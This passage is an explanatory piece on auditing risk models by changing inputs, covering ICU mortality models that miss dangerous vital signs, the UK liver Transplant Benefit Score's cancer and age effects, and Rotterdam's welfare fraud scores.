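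Selection could plausibly explain the creatinine curve too. People on long-term dialysis have constantly high creatinine, so many patients above 5 may have a stable condition. A patient at 3 or 4 may have kidneys that are failing because of the infection, which is more dangerous. The pneumonia data can't separate the two groups because they record renal failure only as present or absent. If this explains why patients above 5 do better, treating the others sooner might not help. However, selection explains a gradual fall in risk better than sharp bends at 3 and 5, since there is no reason for the mix of patients to change abruptly at round numbers.

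Treatment records would give the most direct evidence. If doctors start treatment at 5, the share of patients treated should jump there, while features that treatment cannot affect, such as age, should not. Patients just below and just above the threshold should be almost equally ill, so the analyst can compare their death rates. If deaths drop where treatment jumps, treatment is by far the most likely cause. If age or the number of chronic diseases also jumps, selection also makes the two groups differ.

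If treatment causes a dip, the dip should move or shrink when doctors change how they treat patients. Lengerich and colleagues report that these effects have weakened over decades as care improved, but have not disappeared. This fits the treatment explanation, but record-keeping also changed over those decades, and better records would reduce selection effects too. A guideline change on a known date would be more informative, particularly if some hospitals adopted it later than others.

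Even then, the comparison at the threshold could show a benefit from treatment only for patients with creatinine near 5, while the estimate of 8,000 deaths also covers people well below that level. Convincing evidence for them would come from a trial that randomly assigns some patients with moderately high creatinine to earlier treatment.

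## Test patients with dangerous readings: models that fail to respond

Doctors could find the strange effects in the pneumonia model by reading its curves. Many intensive care models have no such curves, because they process many measurements hour by hour. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested such models in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (*Communications Medicine*, 2025). They took the records of real patients in good condition, replaced some readings with dangerous ones, and checked whether the predicted risk of death rose. They report that the models that predict deaths in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases.

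Often the score stayed low as the readings got worse. A flat curve is monotone, so a check for dips will pass a model whose score does not depend on blood sugar at all. For most vital signs, very low and very high readings are both dangerous, so the right curve is U-shaped and a curve that only rises is wrong at the low end.

### Building the test patients

The first task was to predict from 48 hours of intensive-care records whether a patient would die in hospital. Pias and colleagues used 21,139 records from MIMIC-III, in 13.2% of which the patient died, and 30,681 from eICU, a similar collection. The second task was to predict five-year survival for 248,751 breast cancer patients and 205,555 lung cancer patients in SEER, an American cancer registry.

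They focused on three models for the hospital task. Logistic regression used summaries of each vital sign, such as its mean and maximum. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step and carries information forward, used the hourly values. A channel-wise LSTM first processed each vital sign separately. They also tried a transformer and several tree-based models, and they used a small neural network for cancer.

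Most of the hospital test cases started from five survivors with healthy readings. To test breathing rate, for example, the researchers picked a value within the range in the data, generated 48 hourly readings scattered around it, and left the rest of the record unchanged. They repeated this for each value in the range, then altered two or six vital signs together. Another 970 cases varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding scores for eye, verbal and motor responses. The cases totalled 177,507.

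Two doctors reviewed 18 of the test patients and estimated each one's risk of death. The researchers labelled the rest using published normal ranges, and counted any patient with persistently dangerous readings as a death. But a patient whose only problem is fast breathing may well survive, so a model that raises no alarm is not always wrong. The labels affect the reported failure rates but not the shapes of the curves.

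The labels for breast cancer are harder to defend. Pias and colleagues expected the network to raise an alarm for every tumour of grade 2 or above, and criticised it for raising one in only 7.4% of the grade 3 cases they built from survivors' records. But by their own count, 81% of real patients with grade 3 tumours survived (66,121 of 81,749).

### Gradient ascent and counterfactual search

Twelve of the 18 cases that the doctors reviewed came from gradient ascent. The method starts from a healthy survivor and repeatedly changes a reading xᵢ in the direction that raises the LSTM's predicted risk y:

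xᵢ ← xᵢ + α · ∂y/∂xᵢ

*Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Pias, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, gives this formula, with a step size α between 0.001 and 0.2 depending on the vital sign. After enough steps, a stable patient becomes, for example, one whose blood pressure falls over the 48 hours.

The counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues also follows the model's slope, but it penalises distance from the original record because it looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Gradient ascent has no such penalty and looks for a patient whom the model rates as severely ill. Running the model is enough to confirm a counterfactual, but checking a test case requires an outside judgement, here from the doctors, of how ill such a patient would be.

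In practice the two methods may produce similar cases. The LSTM's average scores for the gradient cases it detected were 0.22 to 0.23, close to its alarm threshold of 0.22.

Neither method is good at finding readings that the model doesn't respond to. If the curve for blood sugar is flat, its slope is zero, so gradient ascent doesn't change blood sugar. In the nine gradient cases with a single worsening reading, systolic pressure fell, breathing sped up or temperature fell, and the LSTM already responded to all of these. To find the flat curves, the researchers had to choose the readings themselves.

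### Where scores stayed flat or moved the wrong way

The share of test patients that each model correctly flagged varied widely:

| | One vital sign altered | Several altered | Gradient cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The LSTM had an advantage in the last column, since its own slope had produced the cases.

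The channel-wise LSTM's score hardly changed with blood sugar or oxygen saturation. For body temperatures below 34°C it rose only to 0.01–0.08, far below the threshold. The ordinary LSTM responded to fast breathing and low temperature, and its curve for systolic blood pressure had the expected U shape. But it missed slow breathing, high temperature, low oxygen and abnormal blood sugar.

A flat score could come from large effects inside a network that cancel each other out. Pias and colleagues checked this by comparing the average activity of the LSTM's 16 internal units for normal and dangerous readings. For blood sugar and diastolic pressure, the difference was mostly 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for low temperature and fast breathing. Most units barely reacted to blood sugar or diastolic pressure, so cancellation is an unlikely explanation.

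Logistic regression failed in another way, predicting lower risk for every patient when the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels together. It had negative coefficients for 13 of the 17 recorded measurements, including temperature, so a high fever lowered the score. This is a wrong-direction effect at the high end of the range, and a straight line can hardly avoid such errors when both extremes are dangerous. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) found the U shape in real data on 8,873 seriously ill patients. At both extremes of blood pressure, more patients died than a linear logistic model predicted, although the model looked well calibrated when patients were grouped by predicted risk.

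The coma scale produced the clearest reversals. For a patient with full eye and verbal scores, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death when the motor score was 1, the worst possible, and 58% when it was 3. The ordinary LSTM's predicted risk also fell at the most severe scores. Logistic regression did best, predicting a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury. Lower scores on this scale are always worse, so a linear model suits it.

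Treatment may explain some of these results, as it did for asthma, but the study cannot separate this from a lack of data on extreme readings.

The findings also don't show how hospitals' own systems behave, because Pias and colleagues trained their models on public research data. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) cites a separate estimate that about 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models.

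### Why held-out patients did not reveal the failure

Developers usually test a model on patients they held back from training, here 15% of the hospital records. Even this standard test revealed part of the problem. Pias reports that one model trained on MIMIC-III was right about 88.7% of survivors but only 57% of deaths. With 13.2% deaths, this gives an overall accuracy of about 84.5%, lower than the 86.8% from predicting survival for everyone.

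Checking deaths separately would still not reveal a flat curve. Patients who deteriorate often have several abnormal readings at once, so a model can identify many of them from their breathing and blood pressure without using blood sugar. The held-out patients have the same combinations of readings as the training patients, so good predictions for them do not show how the model's predictions change when only blood sugar changes. Extreme readings are also rare. If 20 of the roughly 3,170 held-out patients had dangerously low blood sugar and the model got all of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

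Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, put the general point this way: training teaches a model which output belongs to each input, and gives no guarantee that the output will change correctly when the input does. They define responsiveness at a point x as the probability that a feasible change produces a target output:

ρ(x) = P(f(x′) is in the target set)

Let x′ be a randomly chosen input that could result from a feasible change to x, and let ρ be the probability that x′ reaches the target score. For a hospital model, x could be a stable patient, x′ the same patient with dangerous readings, and the target any score that triggers an alarm. To conclude that ρ is below τ, with a probability α of being wrong, an analyst needs more than log α / log(1 − τ) samples, none of which reaches the target. With τ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, she needs 299. If none of them triggers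 the alarm, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the feasible versions of the patient with dangerous readings would. The result depends on which versions she counts as feasible, so she still needs medical advice on which to include.

In a later pilot study, *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and behaviour. They trained three models to detect heart disease, with AUCs of 0.849 to 0.900, then raised one reading at a time in 61 test patients. Raising ST depression, a warning sign on a heart trace, should not lower the predicted risk, but it did in 77% to 87% of cases. An error this consistent across three kinds of model suggests a problem in the data. Reversed disease labels, for example, would produce the same pattern without affecting the AUC, so an analyst should rule them out before attributing the error to the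 models.

Wu and colleagues also reversed the sign of every blood pressure value and retrained the models. The AUC hardly changed, and they present this as a failure to detect a fault. But a model retrained on reversed values can make the same predictions by reversing the sign of its weight on blood pressure, so there may have been no fault to detect.

### Could such patients exist?

Pias and colleagues measured how far the held-out patients and the test cases were from the training data. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to shift one set of values to match another. The average was 12.4 for the held-out patients and 33.4 for the test cases with several altered vital signs. They accept that poor results are "somewhat expected" on the altered cases, but argue that such patients could arrive at a real hospital and that a model in use there has to cope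 with them.

This reply is convincing for a patient with very low oxygen, but not for every test case. Diastolic pressure is the lower of the two blood pressure readings, so raising it over its whole range while systolic pressure stays normal eventually produces an impossible pair of readings. The coma scale cases include every combination of the three scores. The patient with the 1% risk talks coherently but does not move even in response to pain, which is hard to imagine without paralysis. In the breast cancer tests, tumour sizes run up to 986 millimetres, almost a metre.

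Wu and colleagues filter their cases by setting limits on individual readings. These limits would exclude the giant tumours but not the impossible pairs of blood pressures, so a filter also needs rules about combinations of readings.

*Vital Trace* (2026) runs the test in reverse. It starts from patients with abnormal readings and checks whether the predicted risk falls when one reading recovers, for instance when oxygen saturation rises from below 92% to 95%. These changes are modest and start from real sick patients, so if the score still stays flat, a lack of similar patients in the data is a much weaker explanation.

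Some unusual situations still need constructed data. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) simulates hospital records for mass casualty incidents because ordinary records contain too few of these incidents to test a model on. Developers who test only on held-out patients may not discover a model's weaknesses in such situations until it is in use.

### Attempts at a fix

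Pias and colleagues first tried to correct for the small number of deaths in the data. Two resampling methods, SMOTE and AdaSyn, added artificial examples of patients who died, and reweighting made errors on such patients count for more in training. None helped much. With SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low scores to patients with dangerously high readings. AdaSyn improved its response to high systolic pressure but did poorly in other tests. Reweighting slightly improved the response to low systolic pressure in eICU but worsened it in MIMIC-III. All three methods rely on the deaths already in the data, which cover few of the possible dangerous conditions.

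Changing the type of model helped more. The transformer was about as accurate as the LSTM on held-out patients but responded more strongly to fast breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature. It still missed slow breathing and high temperature. The random forest responded well to most vital signs, but not to fast breathing. Two other tree-based methods hardly responded.

In the dissertation, Pias added medical knowledge to the training by penalising predictions that violate medical rules. The share of patients with critically high blood sugar that the model detected rose by 27%. This shows that a model can learn such a rule, but the model was scored on the same rule in the test cases, so the gain does not establish that it predicts real deaths better. A comparison on real patients with very high blood sugar would show whether it does.

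A hospital can also apply fixed rules before the model, so that a patient with an obviously dangerous reading never depends on its score. Pias and colleagues suggest this but warn that rules for hourly data take a lot of work to write. They also propose software that detects unusual patients and sends them to a doctor, but if it is too strict, doctors will have too many cases to review.

They think large language models could do this filtering, since these have probably learned that an extremely low coma score is dangerous. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll et al., 2025) tested eight such models on 1,001 intensive-care admission notes, changing one vital sign or demographic detail at a time. When a vital sign was changed, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction 67.1% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. The average rose to 87.9% with short notes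 that listed only the vital signs and demographic details, possibly because the full notes contain so much else. The models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Accuracy was again a poor guide to how often a model's predictions moved in the expected direction. On the full notes, GPT-OSS-120B predicted deaths and survivals most accurately, at 88%, but its predictions moved in the expected direction only 64.6% of the time. Phi4-14B's did so most often, at 73.1%, but its accuracy was 28%.

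## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom: adding cancer lowered a patient's priority

Pias and colleagues tested models they had trained for research. Two years earlier, a group of British doctors ran a similar test on a model already used to help decide who got a liver transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced this model, the Transplant Benefit Score, in March 2018. Its slides for hospital staff, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, explain the change. A donated liver used to go first to the local transplant centre, which chose its sickest suitable patient. Under the new scheme, a computer ranks patients across the country and offers the liver to a named person.

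The score applies only to livers from donors who died of a brain injury, which make up about half of donated livers according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. If the donor died because the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still choose the recipient. Children and people with sudden liver failure have separate lists with higher priority. The score mainly ranks adults who have chronic liver disease, with or without hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver.

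### Two predictions and their difference

When a liver becomes available, the program makes two predictions for each patient: how long they would live with this liver, and how long they would live without a transplant. It uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood results, and 7 about the donor, such as age and diabetes. Both predictions stop at five years. The score is

score = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_without(t) dt

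where S(t) is the probability that the patient is still alive after t years. The area under such a curve is the expected time alive within the five years, so the score can be read as days gained, out of a possible 1,826.

Here are three invented patients waiting for the same liver:

| | Expected days with this liver | Expected days without a transplant | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 1,600 | 500 | 1,100 |
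| Patient B | 1,580 | 650 | 930 |
| Patient C | 1,590 | 750 | 840 |

Patient A gets the offer. Suppose the model raises A's expected survival without a transplant to 1,040 days and everything else stays the same. A's score drops to 560, the lowest, and the liver goes to B.

The designers intended this, since a patient who can safely wait should let a sicker one go first, but it becomes dangerous when the prediction is too optimistic. There is also no fixed score that secures an offer. A score of 930 can be enough for one liver but not the next, depending on who else is waiting, so patients cannot tell from their score alone how close they came to an offer.

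### Adding cancer to simulated patients

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, used what-if probing on the score. They simulated patients who had chronic liver disease alone, then gave the same patients cancer and scored them again. The chance of an offer went down, because the model predicted that cancer improves survival without a transplant:

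| Cancer added | Relative effect on survival without a transplant | Middle half of patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One small tumour | 2.08 | 1.38 to 5.05 |
| One large tumour | 1.49 | 1.00 to 3.78 |
| Several tumours | 2.07 | 1.38 to 5.01 |

A value above 1 means that the patient appears to live longer with cancer than without it. This wrong-direction effect is especially odd because liver cancer usually develops in a liver that is already diseased. The simulated patients kept their liver disease and gained a second fatal condition.

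For small tumours, at least three quarters of the simulated patients had a value of 1.38 or more. For large tumours, about a quarter had a value of 1.00 or less, so the model did not predict a benefit for everyone. If the values are ratios of expected days within the five years, as seems likely, a value of 5 is possible only for a patient whose predicted survival without the cancer was less than about a year. In that case, the sickest patients could have lost the most priority from the extra diagnosis.

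The model did treat a large tumour as more dangerous than a small one, so an auditor who compared cancer patients only with each other would have found that tumour size had a sensible effect.

### A model with no term for cancer

The score has no coefficient for having cancer that could have revealed the problem, because NHS Blood and Transplant fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. For survival without a transplant, it used data from 3,859 patients without cancer, registered from 2006 to 2012, and 660 with cancer, registered from 2009 to 2012. Adding cancer to a simulated patient switches that patient from one model to the other.

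A common type of survival model, Cox regression, shows how two reasonable models can give an absurd answer together. It has the form

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β · x)

where S₀ is a baseline survival curve, x holds the patient's features and β their weights. The factor exp(β · x) multiplies the death rate. Suppose one-year survival at baseline is 90% without cancer and 85% with it, and that poor blood results multiply the death rate by 8 in the first model but only by 3 in the second:

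| One-year survival | Good blood results | Poor blood results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model for patients without cancer | 90% | 0.90⁸ = 43% |
| Model for patients with cancer | 85% | 0.85³ = 61% |

These numbers are invented. Each row looks plausible on its own, since poor blood results lower survival in both. Cancer also lowers survival for the patient with good results. Only the last column is absurd, and you notice this only when you compare the same patient across the two rows. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this is why the effect went unnoticed for so long.

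Several factors might have led the cancer model to learn weights that are too small. It was trained on about a sixth as many patients. Few of them probably had livers that were also close to failing, since *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) reports that patients with liver cancer more often have better liver function. The model may therefore have been extrapolating for a simulated patient with both cancer and very poor blood results.

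Selection could produce the same effect even with plenty of data. People join the waiting list because their liver is failing or because they have a tumour. Someone who joins because of a tumour may be fitter than someone with identical blood results who joins because of liver failure. Two common complications, fluid in the abdomen (ascites) and confusion caused by liver disease (encephalopathy), would show some of this difference. NHS Blood and Transplant's slides list both among the factors for survival after a transplant, but not among those for survival without one. Treating the tumour during the wait may also have improved survival, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

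If selection is the whole explanation, the model's prediction that listed patients with cancer outlive listed patients with the same blood results and no cancer could be correct. Its prediction of what happens when a patient already on the list develops a tumour would still be wrong. But the 2023 study is evidence against even the first prediction, because it found that patients with liver cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it. The journal version of that study used a single model for both groups, so the effect of cancer had to appear within that model. A UK model built this way would have let the designers see the effect of cancer before launch.

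### What happened to patients with cancer

Attia and colleagues also looked at national reports on the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when the pandemic suspended it. Patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

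This is strong evidence of harm but weaker evidence that the prediction was wrong, because the score itself affected how long people waited. Suppose everyone on the list has a 1% risk each month of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant. This will happen to 6.8% of those who wait seven months and 11.4% of those who wait twelve, a ratio of about 1.7 even though everyone's monthly risk is the same.

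Even so, the prediction looks doubtful. If cancer halved the monthly risk, a ratio of 1.58 would require patients with cancer to wait nearly 23 months, compared with seven for the others. Comparing deaths per month of waiting among patients with similar blood results would settle whether the prediction is right.

Four transplant specialists defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). One of them, Varuna Aluvihare, belonged to the core group of the committee that developed the scheme. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the specialists argue that young people with cancer have more stable livers, that they do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back, and that the new score has reduced deaths on the waiting list.

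Stable liver function is a fair reason for many patients with cancer to rank low. According to the 2023 study, most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. But the score already accounts for blood results, and Attia and colleagues held everything except the cancer fixed, so better liver function in the average cancer patient does not explain the drop.

The risk of recurrence is also a good reason to lower a patient's priority, but it should do so by shortening predicted survival after the transplant. In the simulations, the chance of an offer fell because predicted survival without a transplant went up. A low rank may sometimes have been correct, but this way of calculating it would also lower the rank of patients whose tumours were unlikely to return.

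Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied to the original letter in the same issue of the journal, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites both when it notes that NHS Blood and Transplant had adjusted the score to deal with an unintended consequence for patients with cancer. So by 2025 the patient groups treated the problem as established and wanted to know whether the adjustment had solved it.

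### Age and the five-year limit

The complaint that reached the newspapers was about age. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who found out by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned how the score affected younger people from a web calculator. The calculator was built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

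A modelling study from 2024, which the patient groups quote in their statement, tested this with records from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Of 2,093 patients assessed there since 2002, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough for the UK list. The researchers combined these records with synthetic data and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. Standard measures of liver disease gave the two groups the same median severity. The benefit score did not:

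| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Trivedi's word "impossible" is a slight overstatement. The study found that many younger patients needed extremely severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, so some could reach one. But only a quarter of the younger group scored above 1,095, while three quarters of the older group scored above 1,116. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list.

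Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row, where the groups differ by 598 days, compared with 26 days in the second. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the small difference in the second row to the five-year limit. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's prediction is close to four and a half years, and the decades that a young person might gain are not counted.

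Two patients with values close to those medians, and invented lifetimes, show what the limit does:

| Years | Aged 32 | Aged 62 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| With a transplant, first five years only | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| With a transplant, whole life | 30 | 14 |
| Gain within five years | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Gain over a whole life | 27.6 | 13.3 |

The ranking reverses. The younger patient comes first only if the period is long enough for her advantage after the transplant to exceed her advantage without one, which here is 1.7 years. After five years she has no advantage, so a slightly longer period would make little difference.

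The designers chose a five-year limit because their follow-up data went no further. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the limit would understate how much young adults stood to gain.

The limit cannot explain why the model predicts that older patients will survive without a transplant for less than a third as long as younger patients with equally severe liver disease. Age makes people more fragile, so shorter survival is plausible, but the size of the difference is harder to judge because patients leave the waiting-list data when they get a transplant. If centres under the old scheme transplanted deteriorating young patients faster than deteriorating older ones, the records would contain too few deaths among the young, and the model would overestimate how long they could wait. The researchers mention bias in the waiting-list data as a possible limitation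 of the score's predictions.

The effect of adding cancer on the prediction is hard to defend for any purpose. But the age effect may be roughly right for a five-year gain and badly wrong for a lifetime gain, so whether it is an error depends on what the scheme is trying to maximise. In the 2024 study, American and continental European schemes, which rank patients mainly by severity, show no such preference for older people.

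### Fewer deaths overall

Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Survival from the day a patient joined the list improved, and survival after the transplant did not get worse.

Before launch, the designers had simulated four ways of allocating 629 donors' livers among 1,287 patients registered in 2013:

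| Who gets the liver | Died or removed as too ill | Expected patient-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of deaths, so ranking patients only by how soon they would die without a transplant saved as many lives as the full benefit score. The full score added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4%. Narayanan and colleagues likewise suspect that the real scheme saved lives by measuring need better or by sharing livers nationally, and that predicting survival after the transplant contributed little.

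This makes an error in the prediction of survival without a transplant more serious, because that prediction has the most influence on a patient's priority. The simulation was also poorly suited to finding such an error. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a different liver, so the patient-years are expected values from a model. If that model overestimates how long patients with cancer survive without a transplant, leaving them on the list looks less harmful than it is.

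Total deaths can fall while one group does worse. Patients with cancer made up about 20% of adults joining the elective list in the year before the scheme began. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer, and under the old scheme 10% of each group die or become too ill for a transplant, 100 people in all. A new scheme lowers the rate to 7% for the 800 without cancer (56 people) and raises it to 11% for the 200 with cancer (22 people). The total falls from 100 to 78, but the number among patients with cancer rises from 20 to 22. Their rate is now 1.57 times that of the other patients, almost exactly the ratio Attia and colleagues found in the real records.

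The evaluation and the letter can therefore both be correct. Comparing overall deaths before and after the launch is the right way to test whether the scheme is better than the old one, but it provides little evidence about whether the score is right for any particular group.

Later results are also less impressive than those of the first two years. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%. A fall in the supply of livers, which no ranking rule can make up for, may be part of the reason. Transplants from brain-dead donors averaged about 660 a year over the scheme's first seven and a half years, compared with 819 in the year before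 it began.

### Changes up to 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's weights and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022, five months before the *Lancet* letter appeared. Narayanan and colleagues say this update corrected the bias against patients with cancer but did not address the age problem. The letter's figures on removals come from the years before the update. An analyst could partly check whether the update worked by adding cancer to the same simulated patients again and scoring them with the new weights.

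On 23 May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant made a smaller change by setting the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The effect had been statistically significant, so this was a manual edit, like removing the asthma term from the pneumonia model.

A formal review of the scheme then proposed replacing much of it. *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft report by PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (often diagnosed in fairly young adults), sets out the main recommendations. Priority would depend on a score based on need, which adds quality of life and other clinical factors to the usual measure of liver disease. Age would no longer enter the calculation unadjusted. Patients with cancer would join everyone else in a single system that gives standard extra points for certain diagnoses,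 and patients could appeal against their priority.

Extra points are cruder than a survival model, but a committee can see exactly how much a diagnosis raises or lowers a patient's score. A score based on need would probably have to include such points. In the 2023 correspondence, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the severity score used in other countries, also has problems with cancer patients.

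The review has been slow to affect patients. PSC Support complains that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October, lists changes only to the rules on splitting livers and on how many livers a centre may accept at once. In November the organisation's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

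The review committee had finished by December, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter with four other doctors and researchers, and Mumford heads the organisation's statistical work on donation and transplantation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

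The draft also recommends an official calculator for priority scores. Doctors and patients could then change one fact at a time and see how the score changes, as Meredith did with an unofficial one.

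## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam: changing one attribute for every person

Journalists tested a welfare model from the Dutch city of Rotterdam on real records, whereas the doctors who tested the liver score gave simulated patients an extra diagnosis. The journalists changed one attribute for every person in the city's training data, then scored everyone again. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, published the results with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

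The model estimated how likely a person on welfare was to be breaking the rules. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used it to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and referred the top tenth for investigation, though it usually investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some investigations involved only documents such as bank statements. In others, officials visited people's homes and counted the toothbrushes. People could lose some or all of their benefits over small errors.

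### The model and how the journalists obtained it

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model. The city took over in 2018 and retrained it every year. The version from 2020 and 2021 has 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions. It adds up the trees' outputs and scales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Its 315 features include age, gender, neighbourhood, Dutch skills, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' opinions. Rotterdam trained the model on data from 12,707 people the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake.

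The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting violations than random selection. About 21% of the people the city selected at random had broken a rule. If the evaluation measured the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would find one in about 32 of 100 investigations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, looked at another of the city's accuracy measures and called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the figure of 32 is right, but about two out of three investigations would still find nothing.

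Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to get the material. It sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam released its model. The city first sent the training code, a list of the features and their importance, and its performance evaluations. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier Lighthouse Reports article, relied on the source code alone, which allowed only a partial audit. After long negotiations, the city also released the trained model as a file that anyone with the right software could run.

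Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a histogram of each feature. The page's source code contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep it until publication. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), the public had to wait six years after the model's launch for a full picture of how it worked.

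### Copying the dataset

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and left the other features alone. They then ran the model on both copies, which gave each person two scores. The average effect of gender is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [f(woman, cᵢ) − f(man, cᵢ)]

where cᵢ again stands for the other features of person i. The average score in one copy is a point on a partial dependence plot, and one person's scores in the different copies are points on that person's individual curve.

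They also counted how many people in each copy scored above a cut-off that 10% of the original records exceeded. If changing an attribute doesn't affect the scores, this high-risk share stays at about 10%.

For a feature with several values, such as the number of children, they made one copy for each value. For features with thousands of values, they picked a few. For days at the current address, they used 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They chose exact values rather than ranges because a tree splits people at an exact cut-off, and a range could include values on both sides of it.

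Many features depend on each other. A person listed as a parent must have at least one child, for example, so the journalists changed both features together. They found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data. *FairLay-ML* (2024) similarly warns that changing a person's sex from male to female in the census records can give a false result if the record still describes the person as a husband.

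### Why the gender gap grew

The journalists also compared the real men and women in the data. Women scored 0.01 higher on average. In the copies, where only gender differed, the gap was almost 0.02.

The real groups differ in more than gender, and some of those differences favour women. Lighthouse Reports suggests that women might have better Dutch skills. Suppose a model starts everyone at 0.45, adds 0.02 for women and adds 0.05 for poor Dutch. If 40% of women and 60% of men have poor Dutch, women average 0.49 and men 0.48. The averages differ by 0.01, although the model adds 0.02 to every woman's score.

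The city acted only on the highest scores, where the average gap of 0.02 matters more because fewer people have such scores. In the copies, about 11.3% of people were high-risk as women and 9.0% as men, so women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group. If the scores follow a bell curve, these shares fit a shift of 0.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

For parenthood, changing the attribute alone had the opposite result and shrank the gap:

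| | Comparing real groups | Changing only this attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women compared with men | Average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents | Almost 17% high-risk | 10.9% high-risk with one child |
| People who had not passed the Dutch requirement, compared with those who had | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Most of the difference for parents therefore comes from other features that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Removing the parenthood features would do little to reduce this difference, whereas removing gender could narrow the gap between men and women or even reverse it.

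### Language, age and combined profiles

About 20 features describe a person's Dutch, including how well they speak and write it, and whether they have passed the language requirement for people on welfare. Changing only one of these features can produce a contradictory record, such as a person who has failed the requirement but is fluent in Dutch. It may also understate the effect of a trait that many features describe. When the journalists changed the Dutch proficiency features together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch.

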